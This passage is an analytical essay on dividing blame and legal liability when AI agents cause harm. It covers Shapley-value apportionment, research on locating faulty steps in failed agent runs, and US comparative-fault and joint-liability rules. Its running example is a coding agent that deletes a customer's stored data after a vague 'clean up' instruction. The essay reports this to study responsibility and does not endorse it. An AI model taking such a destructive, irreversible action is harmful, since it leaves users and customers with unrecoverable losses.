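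The score is weak evidence about AI agents in general, because the researchers chose OpenClaw as a compelling illustration and worked from three public sources. The incident also isn't a case of many hands in van de Poel's sense, because somebody set the agent running and may well deserve blame. That person is hard to find, but requiring agents to carry their operator's identity might solve that problem.

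Thompson's remedy is harder to apply across a supply chain than inside a single organisation. A government department can appoint an overseer with authority over all its officials, but no company in the chain has that authority over the others. The companies would have to agree to share information about risks, and whether they deserve blame for not doing so depends partly on how difficult it would have been.

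### Blame for failing to coordinate

Friedenberg and Halpern account for this difficulty in their measure of blame. They begin with an example of 100 fishermen who live by a lake. If ten or more overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish and concludes that holding back would achieve nothing, so he overfishes too, and the fish die. An earlier formula for individual blame gives each fisherman a score close to zero because none of them believed he could change the outcome, although the fishermen as a group are plainly to blame.

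Their solution is to calculate the group's blame first. For each feasible way in which the group could have coordinated, they multiply the reduction in the probability of harm by a discount for cost:

$$\text{group blame} = \delta \times \frac{N - c}{N}$$

Here $\delta$ is the reduction in probability, $c$ is the extra cost of coordinating and $N$ sets how heavily cost counts. The group's blame is the highest value the formula gives for any feasible plan. Suppose monitoring and fines would have reduced the chance of losing the fish from 100% to 20%, at a cost equal to 30% of $N$. The group's blame is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the fishermen had no common language and coordinating would have cost 95% of $N$, the group's blame falls to 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04.

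Repeating the calculation for every smaller group gives a characteristic function, and the Shapley value uses it to divide the group's total blame among its members. If all the fishermen were in the same position, each one's blame would be 0.0056 in the first case. These small shares add up to the group's entire blame, which the individual formula left out.

The discount for cost is reasonable when nature or chance creates the obstacle, but companies create many of their own. If confidentiality agreements make it expensive for a developer and its deployers to compare incident reports, the formula lowers their blame for not comparing them. The analysis should start earlier, as it did for the driver with broken brakes. The plans open to the group should then include signing agreements that let them share safety information.

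### The seven-member committee

Friedenberg and Halpern's main example is the committee whose bill fails although everyone wanted it to pass. The bill needs four of seven votes, and five members vote no. The first of these five believed that each of the other six members had a 60% chance of voting yes. The member also believed that any group could lobby, at a cost of 100 units per lobbyist, and that each lobbyist would raise every colleague's chance of voting yes by five percentage points. Changing the member's own vote would have cost another 2,000 units.

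With the member voting no, the bill had a 54% chance of passing. If all seven had lobbied, using 700 units in total, its chance would have risen by 0.453, to almost 100%. The published results imply that $N$ is 5,000, so the discount is 14% (700/5,000), which reduces the group's blame from 0.453 to 0.390.

The member's own blame is the average amount that joining adds to the blame of groups of different sizes. The middle column of the table shows these amounts. The last column shows them for a member who believed that each lobbyist would raise colleagues' chances by only three points:

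| Colleagues already in the group | Added if lobbying is strong | Added if lobbying is weak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.196 | 0.183 |
| 1 | 0.115 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.077 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.026 |
| Average (the member's blame) | 0.073 | 0.079 |
| Whole group's blame | 0.390 | 0.317 |

The amounts for the larger groups partly explain why the member's blame rises when lobbying is weak, while the committee's falls. Six strong lobbyists would have raised the bill's chance of passing to 98%, leaving a seventh person almost nothing to add. Six weak ones would have raised it only to 88%. In small groups, the member's own vote also matters more when lobbying is weak.

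If lobbying is strong and changing the member's vote costs only 500 units, the member's blame rises to 0.120, because changing that vote becomes the best plan for more of the small groups. The committee's total stays at 0.390 because its best plan is still for everyone to lobby and for this member to keep voting no.

Even a member who voted yes gets a blame score of 0.022, for not lobbying the others. This seems right for AI companies too. A developer that repairs its own agent has done better than one that does nothing, but if it knew the deployer had no backups, it could also have said so.

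All these scores depend on beliefs about the chances and costs. Friedenberg and Halpern allow the calculation to use either a member's own beliefs or those that society thinks a reasonable person should have had. A court would need the reasonable-person standard. If it used each company's own beliefs, it would calculate the shares from different estimates, and they would not be shares of the same total.

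### Does individual blame have to add up?

In *Collective Responsibility* (1968), the philosopher D. E. Cooper argues that a group's blame is not always the sum of its members' blame. He thinks responsibility is sometimes like a delicious stew, whose ingredients need not be delicious by themselves. In one example, the members of a tennis club pay their subscriptions, come to the social events and try to be friendly, but the club has no team spirit and eventually closes. Cooper holds the club responsible because it fell short of what people expect of a club, even though each member did what people expect of a member.

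It is doubtful that this club deserves blame at all. Calling it a bad club may be no more of an accusation than calling it badly located. Cooper would answer that responsibility doesn't require a real chance to avoid the outcome. An unskilled driver may be to blame for a crash that most drivers would have avoided, even if that driver could not have. But the natural explanation is that the driver could have stayed off the road and should have. Similarly, a company that could not have foreseen how two components would interact may be to blame for deploying them together without testing. Tracing blame back to earlier decisions will often reveal individual faults, so responsibility that belongs only to the group is probably rarer than it looks.

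The Shapley value can't settle the matter, because its efficiency axiom already assumes that the members' shares add up to the whole.

Another objection accepts that individuals are to blame but denies that they share a fixed amount of blame. Philosophers call the assumption of a fixed total the "pie fallacy", because it treats responsibility as a pie in which each extra person makes the slices smaller. If only one camper had been careless, that camper would have been fully responsible for destroying the lodge. A second careless camper elsewhere in the forest does not make the first one's conduct better or the first fire less destructive. Both campers are fully responsible, so their responsibility adds up to 200%.

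If the lodge would have survived either fire alone, it is more plausible that each camper is only partly responsible, because each fire contributed only part of what destroyed it. This would be equally true if lightning had started the second fire. The Shapley value gives the campers half each whether one fire was enough or both were needed, so it misses a difference that matters for blame. Other rules let the total vary (the Banzhaf index assigns 150% in the case of Paul's car), but that alone doesn't make them good measures of guilt.

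Compensation has to add up to the owner's loss, whereas blame has no fixed total, but a court can still use degrees of blame to decide each party's share of the compensation. If the lodge was worth $300,000, two campers who are equally and fully to blame would pay $150,000 each. The first camper pays half as much because the second was also careless, but deserves just as much criticism. A fine doesn't have to match the owner's loss, so a regulator could impose the full amount on each camper.

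Blame should also be kept separate from compensation when the scores add up to less than 100%. If a group's blame for the customer's $100,000 loss were 0.39, a court that treated this score as the share to be paid would award only $39,000. The court would do better to award the full loss and divide it in proportion to the individual scores, so that a company with a score of 0.26 would pay twice as much as one with 0.13.

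This solution fails if every company's score is zero, because there is no ratio to use. The Shapley value doesn't help if its baseline is due care, because a party that took due care owes nothing. This is one version of what writers on AI call a responsibility gap. The customer bears the whole loss unless an insurer covers it, or a contract or a rule of strict liability makes somebody else pay.

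## Estimating contributions from evidence

The losses in the deleted-data table are invented. In a real dispute, somebody has to find out what would have happened if the deployer had kept a backup or the user had written a clearer instruction. The most direct way is to rerun the event with one party's conduct changed and see how much data survives. For that, an investigator needs a record of how things stood when the agent started work:

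| Party | What the investigator needs | What changes in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The exact model version and its settings | A repaired agent replaces the faulty one |
| Deployer | The standing instructions, tools, permissions and a copy of the stored data | The agent works with a backup in place |
| User | The whole conversation with the agent | A clear instruction replaces "clean up" |

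To estimate an agent's contribution to a failure, investigators need more than a log of what it wrote. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 220 failed runs of three agent systems, recording what each component received and produced. With the full record, including a description of the system, an AI investigator correctly identified the faulty component in 66% of cases and the faulty step in 30%. Without the inputs and system description, the rates were 54% and 17%.

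### Counting the reruns

Three parties form eight groups, including the empty group. The entries for everyone careless and for nobody careless are already known. Each extra party doubles the number of groups, so ten parties form 1,024 and twenty form more than a million.

Each entry also needs many reruns, because a language model can behave differently every time. If the agent destroys the data in about half of its reruns, estimating that probability from 100 reruns gives a standard error of five percentage points. At 100 reruns per entry, three parties require 600 reruns and ten require 102,200.

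The usual shortcut is to average what each party adds to the loss over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. The amounts in each order sum to the whole loss, so the averages do too. In the deleted-data example, the developer adds between $10,000 and $70,000 depending on the order, and the average of 100 random orders would usually fall within about $5,400 of the true $40,000. Halving that error takes four times as many orders.

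Sampling saves more work when there are more parties. With ten parties, 100 sampled orders would still require evaluating about 480 of the 1,024 possible groups. With twenty, they would require at most 1,900 of more than a million.

### Replaying a crash

*Who is Responsible?* calculates shares of responsibility for road accidents from a recording of how the vehicles moved. The method divides the road into cells and the recording into time steps. At each step, it assumes that a chosen group of drivers takes the actions that make a crash least likely, while the others do what they did in the recording. It also assumes that everyone drives as safely as possible from the next step on, which isolates the effect of the choices at that one step. The method adds up the chance of a crash over all the steps and repeats this for every group.

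The groups consist of drivers who behave safely, so a driver who joins can only lower the chance of a crash, and the Shapley values are negative or zero. Dividing each value by the total makes the negative values positive and gives shares that add up to 1, which the researchers call degrees of responsibility. These shares don't show how much of the risk nobody could have avoided, whereas Mu and Najib's method for the icy junction does.

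The researchers simulated three kinds of crash described by the US road safety agency:

| Crash | Degrees of responsibility | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| A car hits a stationary pedestrian while a second car drives alongside | First car 1, second car 0 | 3.0 seconds |
| A car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle, with an SUV nearby | Car 0.5, motorcycle 0.5, SUV 0 | 88.5 seconds |
| An SUV leaving a gas station merges into the path of a truck | SUV 1, truck 0 | 1.6 seconds |

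The first result is hard to dispute, but the other two depend on the choice of baseline. The measure assigns the motorcyclist half the responsibility because stopping would have prevented the crash, whether or not the motorcycle had the right of way. It assigns the truck none because the researchers gave the truck no option but to continue in its lane. If the truck could have braked, it might well have received a share too. The researchers acknowledge that their measure leaves out traffic law and convention, so a court would have to use due care as the baseline instead of the safest possible action.

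The tests were also easy in that every simulated vehicle moved exactly as its driver intended. Even so, computing time rose from a few seconds with two vehicles to a minute and a half with three. Ten vehicles on the same eight cells could occupy more than a billion combinations of positions.

One proposed shortcut saves time by leaving out any driver who could not have reduced the risk by some minimum amount alone. This is dangerous when a harm is overdetermined. None of the three people who leaned on Paul's car could have saved it alone, so all three would escape blame. A second shortcut ignores vehicles that are far from the crash. It seems safer where distant vehicles matter less, and the limit on its error shrinks quickly as the calculation includes more neighbours.

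### A causal model of shared decisions

Qi and colleagues use a structural causal model, a set of equations that express each variable in terms of its causes and chance. To find out what would have happened, the investigator replaces one equation and keeps the chance factors consistent with what was observed. In their medical example, an AI reads an X-ray and reports how confident it is. Its diagnosis stands if it is confident, and otherwise it passes the case to a doctor.

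Written as a formula, the measure of blame described earlier is

$$\text{blame} = \gamma \times \max\{0,\ P(\text{error with the AI}) - P(\text{error with humans alone})\}$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount of at most 1 that reflects any savings in cost.

Qi and colleagues have two objections to dividing blame with the Shapley value. The first, discussed earlier, is that it can penalise whoever contributes most to a shared task. The second is that existing methods measure blame with real-world probabilities, when an AI should be judged by what it ought to have considered. They don't want overconfidence to excuse a model for failing to ask for help. But this second objection concerns the numbers in the characteristic function, not the way the Shapley value divides them. Friedenberg and Halpern already allow the calculation to use the beliefs of a reasonable person.

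To test the framework, Qi and colleagues used a collection of 5,863 chest X-rays. A simple neural network played the AI and a stronger network played the doctor. Compared with the stronger network working alone, the combination's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 0.896 to 0.831. It made 158 errors:

| Type of error | Number | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The AI did not ask, and the "doctor" would have been right | 73 | The AI and the designer of the referral rule |
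| The AI did not ask, and the "doctor" would also have been wrong | 83 | The AI and the designer of the referral rule |
| The AI asked, and the "doctor" was wrong | 2 | The "doctor" |

The AI and the designer are responsible for 156 errors, but asking for help would have prevented only 73 of them. So more than half of their responsibility rests on what the AI should have done rather than on any difference it made. No human doctor took part, so the figures don't show how blame would be divided in a hospital.

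In a second test, Qi and colleagues replaced one of two human essay graders with GPT-4. The new grades' agreement with the original ones was 0.478, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the researchers treated the remaining 0.522 as the degree of blame. This assumes the original human grades were always right.

Neither test divides responsibility between the AI and the designer. A court that wanted percentages would need another rule, such as the Shapley value.

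### Finding the faulty step

Researchers who study teams of language-model agents have mostly used a method that takes less work than building a causal model. They ask another language model to read the log of a failed run and name the step where it went wrong. The Who&When benchmark introduced this task in 2025 with 184 failures, each labelled with a single faulty step. *AgenTracer* reported that the leading reasoning models of the time were generally less than 10% accurate.

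Accuracy has since improved. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, trained a small network on the internal activity of an open-weight model as it reads a log. Their method found the faulty step in 45.4% of logs from Who&When's automatically designed teams and 33.3% of logs from its hand-designed ones. The next-best method they compared scored 39.8% and 24.1%.

ReCast scored 91.4% on *Who&When Pro*, a newer benchmark. It contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and then injecting one error, so the step where each failure started is known. But injected errors can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in one of the benchmark's agent systems, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the error in 310 of 311 runs. In that system and one other, a simple classifier that looked at each step in isolation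 found 95–100% of the faulty steps.

Judge models trained on the first system's labels scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao added ordinary task-related reasoning after the error, their scores fell by 31 to 99 points. They did not test ReCast, but it was trained on other runs from the same benchmark and could have learned similar cues. If an expert relies on such a tool in court, the other side should ask for this kind of test.

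The labels are also open to dispute. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026), three experienced AI engineers independently marked the faulty steps in 289 logs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and 56.1% were marked by just one engineer. Some disagreements repeated the baseline problem at the level of a single step, because the engineers had different ideas of how to do the task. For example, someone who expects an agent to search the web first will call it a mistake to start by writing code, while someone else will find this acceptable.

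### Rerunning the agent from each step

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replaced judgement with experiment. They took failed runs of a coding agent, restored the computer to its state after various steps, and let the agent continue many times from each. The fraction of successful continuations estimates the agent's chance of success at that point. A step's share of the failure is the fall in that chance divided by the chance at the start:

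$$\rho_t = \frac{V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)}{V(h_0)}$$

Here $V(h_t)$ is the chance of success after step $t$. If an agent's chance of success starts at 80%, falls to 50% when it misreads a file, and falls to zero when it edits the wrong module, the first mistake has a share of 37.5% and the second 62.5%. The shares of a failed run add up to 100%, as efficiency requires. They correspond to a single row of the Shapley table, the one in which the steps join in the order they happened.

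Analyzing each failure took an average of 331 continuations. Shen and colleagues then gave the logs of 47 failed runs to four leading models, which identified a faulty step 162 times. In 107 of these answers (66%), the agent's measured chance of success did not fall at the chosen step, and only seven answers identified the step where it fell most. A human annotator did only a little better, as there was no measured fall at five of the ten chosen steps that were tested. The experiment could have missed small falls, since the researchers often ran only 16 continuations on each side of a step. Still, it suggests a plausible reading of a log is weak evidence of causation.

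Reruns also need a control, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt by chance. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had a model read a failed run in a simulated online retailer's back office and replace one action. The original agent then continued five times from the new action and, as a control, five times from the old one. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them.

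A repair can prevent a harm without identifying its cause. For example, a bystander who copied the customer's data a minute before the deletion would have prevented the loss, but nobody would say the bystander caused the loss by not copying it. Canale and Soulis make the same distinction and claim only to measure which interventions work.

### From the faulty step to the party at fault

In the deleted-data example, the faulty step is probably the command that deleted the files. The model issued it, but a court cannot work out from that fact how to divide $100,000 among three companies. Long before the log begins, the developer decided not to repair the agent and the deployer decided not to keep backups. These decisions are not steps in the run, so a tool that ranks steps cannot select them.

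Shen and colleagues' shares have the same limit. The researchers compare each step with the agent's own usual performance, so anything that makes the agent unreliable from the start only lowers the baseline. They call a task "doomed" if the agent succeeds at most one time in eight, because there is then no step to locate as the source of the failure. A developer that released an agent this unreliable would therefore receive no share of the blame.

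The labels that Chen and colleagues assign depend on a judgment about each agent's duties. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it, they attribute the failure to the second agent's step. This can help an engineer decide which component to repair. Applied to companies, the same rule would put the whole loss on the last party that should have checked. That party is probably the user, who owes only $20,000 under the Shapley value.

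If one deployer runs every agent in a team, blame is divided among companies the same way whichever agent made the faulty step. If different companies supply the agents, knowing which agent made it is useful evidence, but the court must still ask whether that agent's supplier was careless and whether someone else should have limited the damage.

### When the event cannot be repeated

Rerunning a task from a saved state does not guarantee that the rerun will reproduce the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this on 24 simulated tasks in which tools sometimes failed at random. Five reruns from the same saved state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 tasks when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had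 left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference. An expert who shows a court five matching reruns has therefore not proved that they reproduce the incident.

That test used a fixed script instead of a language model, and none of the differences changed the final result. Real agents are harder to replay. Shen and colleagues could exactly reconstruct only 74% of the runs they tried, even with no network connection. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may be unavailable for models that run on a provider's servers.

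The alternative is to compare averages over many reruns, starting with reruns in which nothing has changed. If the unchanged agent destroys the data in three of every 100 reruns, the average loss is $3,000, although the customer lost $100,000. As with the cars at the icy junction, a court could use such averages to set the ratio between the shares, but not the size of the award.

Reruns also require the original model. If the developer kept no copy, an investigator can test only its successor, which may not have the fault. The developer's own baseline is even harder to test because it requires a repaired version of the same agent, and perhaps nobody built one. A later release is a poor substitute because it will differ in many other ways.

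This gap can change the shares a great deal. Suppose reruns confirm every entry in the deleted-data table except the loss with a sound agent, a vague instruction and no backup. The original table puts that loss at $30,000. Someone who thinks a repaired agent would have asked before deleting anything would put it at zero, while someone who thinks "clean up" would have misled almost any agent might say $90,000:

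| Loss with a repaired agent, a vague instruction and no backup | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| 30 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 90 | 20 | 50 | 30 |

All three causal models fit everything that happened, so better logs of the incident could not show which one is right. Only an experiment with a repaired agent could, and the developer is probably the only party able to build that agent. The developer also has the most to gain if the repaired agent performs badly, since every additional $3,000 in that entry reduces its share by $1,000.

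The deployer has a similar advantage where it controls the facts, such as the agent's permissions and the storage settings. A court could give an independent expert access to both companies' systems, or presume that withheld evidence would have hurt the company withholding it, as some liability laws do. Charging each party the lowest of its three shares, in the spirit of Blackstone consistency, would leave $30,000 of the customer's loss uncompensated.

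## From fault percentages to payments

An American jury normally decides the size of the loss and each party's percentage of the fault. In Minnesota, *Comparative Fault; Effect* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2015) requires the court to ask for separate answers to these questions if any party requests them. Suppose the jury in the deleted-data case puts the loss at $100,000 and the fault at 40% for the developer, 40% for the deployer and 20% for the user. These percentages match the Shapley shares, but the jury could have reached them in any way, including by overall impression.

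Once the fault percentages are set, the court reduces the damages for the customer's own fault, if any, and enters a judgment for the rest. The customer then collects from whichever defendants can pay. A defendant that pays more than its share can sue the others for the excess through a claim for contribution. State laws differ at each step, so the same verdict could leave the developer bearing nothing, $40,000 or the full $100,000.

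### The victim's own fault

The customer in the example did nothing wrong. Suppose instead that it ignored advice to keep its own copy of the data, and the jury assigns it 30% of the fault. If the other three split the rest in the same proportions as before, the developer and deployer have 28% each and the user has 14%.

Under pure comparative negligence, the court subtracts 30% from the award and the customer can recover $70,000. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, a victim who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing. Only four states and the District of Columbia still have that rule, according to a survey by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer (2018, updated June 2026).

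Other states bar victims only if their fault exceeds a limit, which can depend on the number of defendants. In Iowa, the victim loses the claim if its fault is greater than that of all the defendants combined (Justia, *Comparative fault*, 2015). The customer's 30% is below the defendants' 70%, so it recovers $70,000. Minnesota compares the victim's fault with each defendant's separately. The customer's 30% is more than any single defendant's share (28% or 14%), so it recovers nothing. A long AI supply chain can therefore defeat a claim that would succeed against one company. If a single company had made all three mistakes, its fault would have been 70% and the customer would have recovered $70,000.

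Any such limit also makes small differences in the percentages very important. The law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026), calls this a "knife-edge problem". A victim who is 50.1% at fault gets nothing, while one who is 49.9% at fault may recover a substantial sum.

### When somebody cannot pay

If the customer is blameless, the court awards the full $100,000. Under several liability, each defendant owes the customer only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the whole award from any one defendant, though never more than $100,000 in total. The choice matters most when one of the defendants is insolvent or impossible to find. The table shows who finally bears the loss, in thousands of dollars:

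| Who cannot pay | Rule | Developer | Deployer | User | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Either | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| User | Several | 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| User | Joint and several | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Deployer | Several | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Deployer | Joint and several | 66.7 | 0 | 33.3 | 0 |

Under several liability, the customer collects $80,000 if the user cannot pay and $60,000 if the deployer cannot pay. Under joint and several liability, the customer collects $100,000 in either case.

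The joint and several rows assume that the solvent defendants divide the unpaid share in proportion to their fault. The developer has twice the user's fault, so it takes on two-thirds of the deployer's $40,000. This reallocation is not automatic. In Nevada, defendants are jointly and severally liable for ordinary negligence if the victim was blameless, but none has to contribute more than its equitable share of the whole liability (Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States*, 2018). If the customer collected everything from the developer and a court applied this limit literally, the developer could recover only $20,000 from the user and would end up paying $80,000 instead of $66,700.

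Reallocation can also shift part of an insolvent defendant's share to the victim. The Minnesota Supreme Court's *Staab v. Diocese of St. Cloud* (2014) gives an example in which a plaintiff with $10,000 of damages is 10% at fault, one defendant is also 10% at fault, and a second defendant is 80% at fault but has no money. Under the old common law, the solvent defendant owed $9,000. A 1978 statute split the insolvent defendant's $8,000 share equally between the plaintiff and the solvent defendant because they were equally at fault, so the solvent defendant owed $5,000 in total. Since 2003, a defendant with so little fault has normally owed only its own share, here $1,000.

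Under Minnesota's separate rule for products, if someone in the chain of manufacture and distribution cannot pay, the court reallocates that party's share only to others in the chain, according to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Apportionment of Damages*. A court that treated the coding agent as a product would probably place the developer and deployer in the chain but not the user. If it then reallocated the insolvent deployer's share under this rule, the developer would bear $80,000 and the user $20,000. The developer might not have to pay the extra share, however, because the court in *Staab* held that the general reallocation rule cannot make a severally liable defendant pay more than its own portion.

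### What a 50% threshold does

Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer counts seven states with pure joint and several liability, fourteen with pure several liability and 29 with a mixture. These labels are rough. Colorado and Idaho are among the 29, but they keep joint liability mainly for defendants who acted together, so three companies that were independently careless would owe separate shares. Connecticut is among the fourteen, but according to the law firm White and Williams, if one defendant's share can't be collected, courts there divide it among the remaining defendants.

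The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* sets out five tracks. Besides the two basic rules, they are joint and several liability with reallocation, a threshold based on the percentage of fault, and a distinction based on the type of damages. California uses the last track. Defendants in negligence cases there are jointly and severally liable for economic losses, but only severally liable for harms such as pain and suffering. If a court treated the value of the deleted data as an economic loss, the customer would have the protection of joint and several liability for that loss.

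Under a threshold rule, a defendant is jointly and severally liable only if its share of the fault is large enough. States that put the threshold at about half disagree about exactly where it lies. The Iowa Legislature's *Joint and several liability* (2026) puts it at 50% or more, and applies joint liability only to economic damages. Minnesota requires more than 50%, and Missouri requires at least 51%, according to Justia's *Joint and several liability of defendants in tort actions* (2018). For a $100,000 economic loss, the most that the customer could collect from the developer, in thousands of dollars, would be:

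| Developer's fault | Iowa | Minnesota | Missouri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 50.5% | 100 | 100 | 50.5 |
| 51% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

*Staab* shows how this can affect a victim. Alice Staab was injured when her husband pushed her wheelchair over an unmarked five-inch drop at a school. The jury put her damages at $224,200.70 and divided the fault equally between her husband, whom she had not sued, and the diocese that ran the school. Because the diocese was not more than 50% at fault, it owed only half. The trial court found the husband's half uncollectible and ordered the diocese to pay that too, but the Supreme Court reversed. One more percentage point of fault would have made the diocese liable for another $112,100.

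When fault is split 40/40/20, nobody reaches any of these thresholds, so the customer collects the same amount as under several liability: $80,000 if the user cannot pay and $60,000 if the deployer cannot. If a single company had been both developer and deployer, as Replit was, its fault would have been 80% and the customer could have collected everything from it. A threshold of about half helps most when one party bears most of the fault, and may do little for people harmed by several companies in a chain. Illinois sets a lower threshold of 25% for losses other than medical expenses, which would make both the developer and the deployer jointly liable, while the user would still owe only $20,000.

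The choice of baseline now affects the customer as well as the defendants. If the jury compares the developer with one that would only have issued a warning, and adopts the resulting Shapley shares, the deployer's share is 71.7%. The customer could then collect the whole loss from the deployer. Two experts who agree on what happened could therefore disagree about whether the customer gets full compensation, only because they assume different precautions by the developer.

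Jurors may not know that a percentage point matters so much. Missouri bars the parties from telling them about the threshold's effect, according to FindLaw's *Joint and several liability of defendants in tort actions* (2025).

### How the defendants settle up

Joint and several liability determines who bears the risk that a defendant cannot pay. It does not determine how solvent defendants should divide the cost among themselves, which depends on the rule for contribution. Suppose all three are solvent and the customer collects the whole $100,000 from the developer. In thousands of dollars, the final burdens could be:

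| Rule for contribution | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to fault | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Equal shares, as in Massachusetts | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| No contribution, as is usual in Alabama | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The customer receives $100,000 in every row. Ferey and Dehez suggest using the Shapley value as a benchmark for what the other defendants owe the one that has paid the victim.

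Separating the two questions has a practical advantage in AI cases. Under several liability, the size of each share limits what the customer can collect, so it matters to the customer what a repaired agent would have done, but the developer and the deployer hold most of the evidence on that. Under joint and several liability, the customer must still prove that a defendant is liable for the loss, but can leave the exact division to the companies.

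Several liability also gives each defendant a reason to blame someone who is not in court. If the jury assigned 30% of the fault to an anonymous person who launched an AI agent, the victim would probably never collect that share of the damages. Florida, which uses several liability, at least requires a defendant to identify the absent party and prove that it was at fault.

### Dividing cartel damages

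European competition law offers a developed example of joint liability followed by a division based on causation. A cartel is a group of competitors that illegally coordinate their prices or output. Under a 2014 EU directive, a customer who paid too much can sue any member for the whole loss, even if the customer bought from a different member. The member that pays can then recover money from the others according to "their relative responsibility for the harm caused". The directive does not specify how to measure this responsibility, and Napel and Welter, in *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, propose using the Shapley value.

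Napel and Welter's characteristic function gives the loss the customer would have suffered if only some of the firms had colluded, while the others obeyed the law and chose their own best response to the cartel's prices. A firm cannot collude by itself, so the function is zero for any single firm. Napel and Welter want a firm's share to depend only on the difference its participation made. By Young's theorem, the Shapley value is the only rule that meets this condition together with symmetry and efficiency.

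In a cartel of two firms, each firm owes half, even if one is ten times larger, because either could have preserved competition by refusing to join.

Larger cartels are more complicated. Napel and Welter write the Shapley value in a form that starts with an equal division and then corrects it:

$$\phi_i = \frac{v(N)}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}\big[\bar v_i(s) - \bar v_{\setminus i}(s)\big]$$

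Here $v(N)$ is the total loss and $n$ is the number of parties. $\bar v_i(s)$ is the average loss caused by groups of $s$ parties that include party $i$, and $\bar v_{\setminus i}(s)$ is the average for groups of the same size without party $i$.

Suppose firms A, B and C colluded and overcharged one of A's customers by €12 a tonne. If only A and one other firm had colluded, the overcharge would have been €6. If only B and C had colluded, it would have been €3, because A would have raised its own price somewhat in response. Each firm starts with an equal share of €4. Pairs that include A would have caused an average overcharge of €6, €3 more than the pair without A, so A owes a third of that difference, €1, on top of its €4, for a total of €5. B and C owe €3.50 each.

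The formula also works for the deleted data. The developer starts with an equal share of $33,300. Alone, it would have caused $10,000 of harm, while the deployer and user would each have caused none. The two pairs that include the developer would have caused an average of $40,000, compared with $30,000 for the pair without it. Both differences are $10,000, and adding a third of their sum, about $6,700, brings the developer's share to $40,000. A court might find this version easier to explain than a list of six orders, since it shows why each party pays more or less than an equal share.

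Napel and Welter prove that a firm can owe more than an equal share for harm to its own customers, even if all the firms have the same size and costs. In their example, cement plants are spaced around a lake, and a southern plant's decision to join a cartel raises prices for southern builders more than a distant northern plant's does. In their model with identical firms and linear demand, the seller's share of the harm to its own customers lies between an equal share and one half. It approaches an equal share when the products are close substitutes, and half when they are very different.

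The seller does not always pay the most. In another of their examples, two of the three cartel members are close rivals, and the third competes only weakly with them. The third firm is responsible for 29.8% of the harm to its own customers, and the other two for 35.1% each. Even outside the cartel, the third firm would have raised its price significantly, mostly because the two close rivals had stopped competing with each other.

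Dividing the damages by market share would be much easier. Napel and Welter tested this and other simple methods in simulated markets with four firms, using shares of sales and revenue with and without the cartel, shares of cartel profit, and an equal division. The method that came closest to the Shapley value varied from market to market. Profit shares performed poorly in five of the six settings but best in the sixth, where two firms competed more intensely with each other than with the rest. A court dividing AI damages by each company's revenue from the product would face a similar problem, because revenue doesn't measure how much harm a company's carelessness added.

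The proposal's main weakness is the information it requires. Napel and Welter quote a practitioner who thinks suitable data will be extremely hard or impossible to obtain in almost all real cases. They reply that rough estimates may be good enough. In related work, they classified each possible smaller cartel as able or unable to sustain a significant overcharge, and the resulting shares were surprisingly accurate.

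This shortcut works badly in the deleted-data case. If a significant loss means at least $50,000, only groups containing both the developer and the deployer cause one, and the shares are 50/50/0. If it means at least $25,000, the deployer and user can also cause one together, and the shares become 16.7/66.7/16.7. Neither split is close to 40/40/20. A finer classification would help, but someone would still have to choose the categories.

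Cartels also differ from accidents because their members chose to cooperate. Napel and Welter note that no firm can form a cartel alone, whereas one careless person's spark may be enough to burn down a barn. Two careless companies therefore need not owe equal amounts. Napel and Welter also suggest that weighted Shapley values may be necessary if one firm led the cartel.

### The case for and against joint and several liability

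When a defendant cannot pay, several liability leaves a blameless victim to bear that defendant's share, while joint and several liability shifts it to the other defendants at fault. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* points out that a claim is therefore worth at least as much to the victim under joint and several liability, and usually more.

The usual objection to joint and several liability is that a rich defendant may have to pay the other defendants' shares after a minor mistake. In an example from Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), a victim who is 1% at fault suffers a $100,000 loss. One defendant is 98% at fault, and a much richer one is 1% at fault. The victim can collect $99,000 from the richer defendant. A large AI developer might often be in the richer defendant's position, because its models reach the public through many smaller companies.

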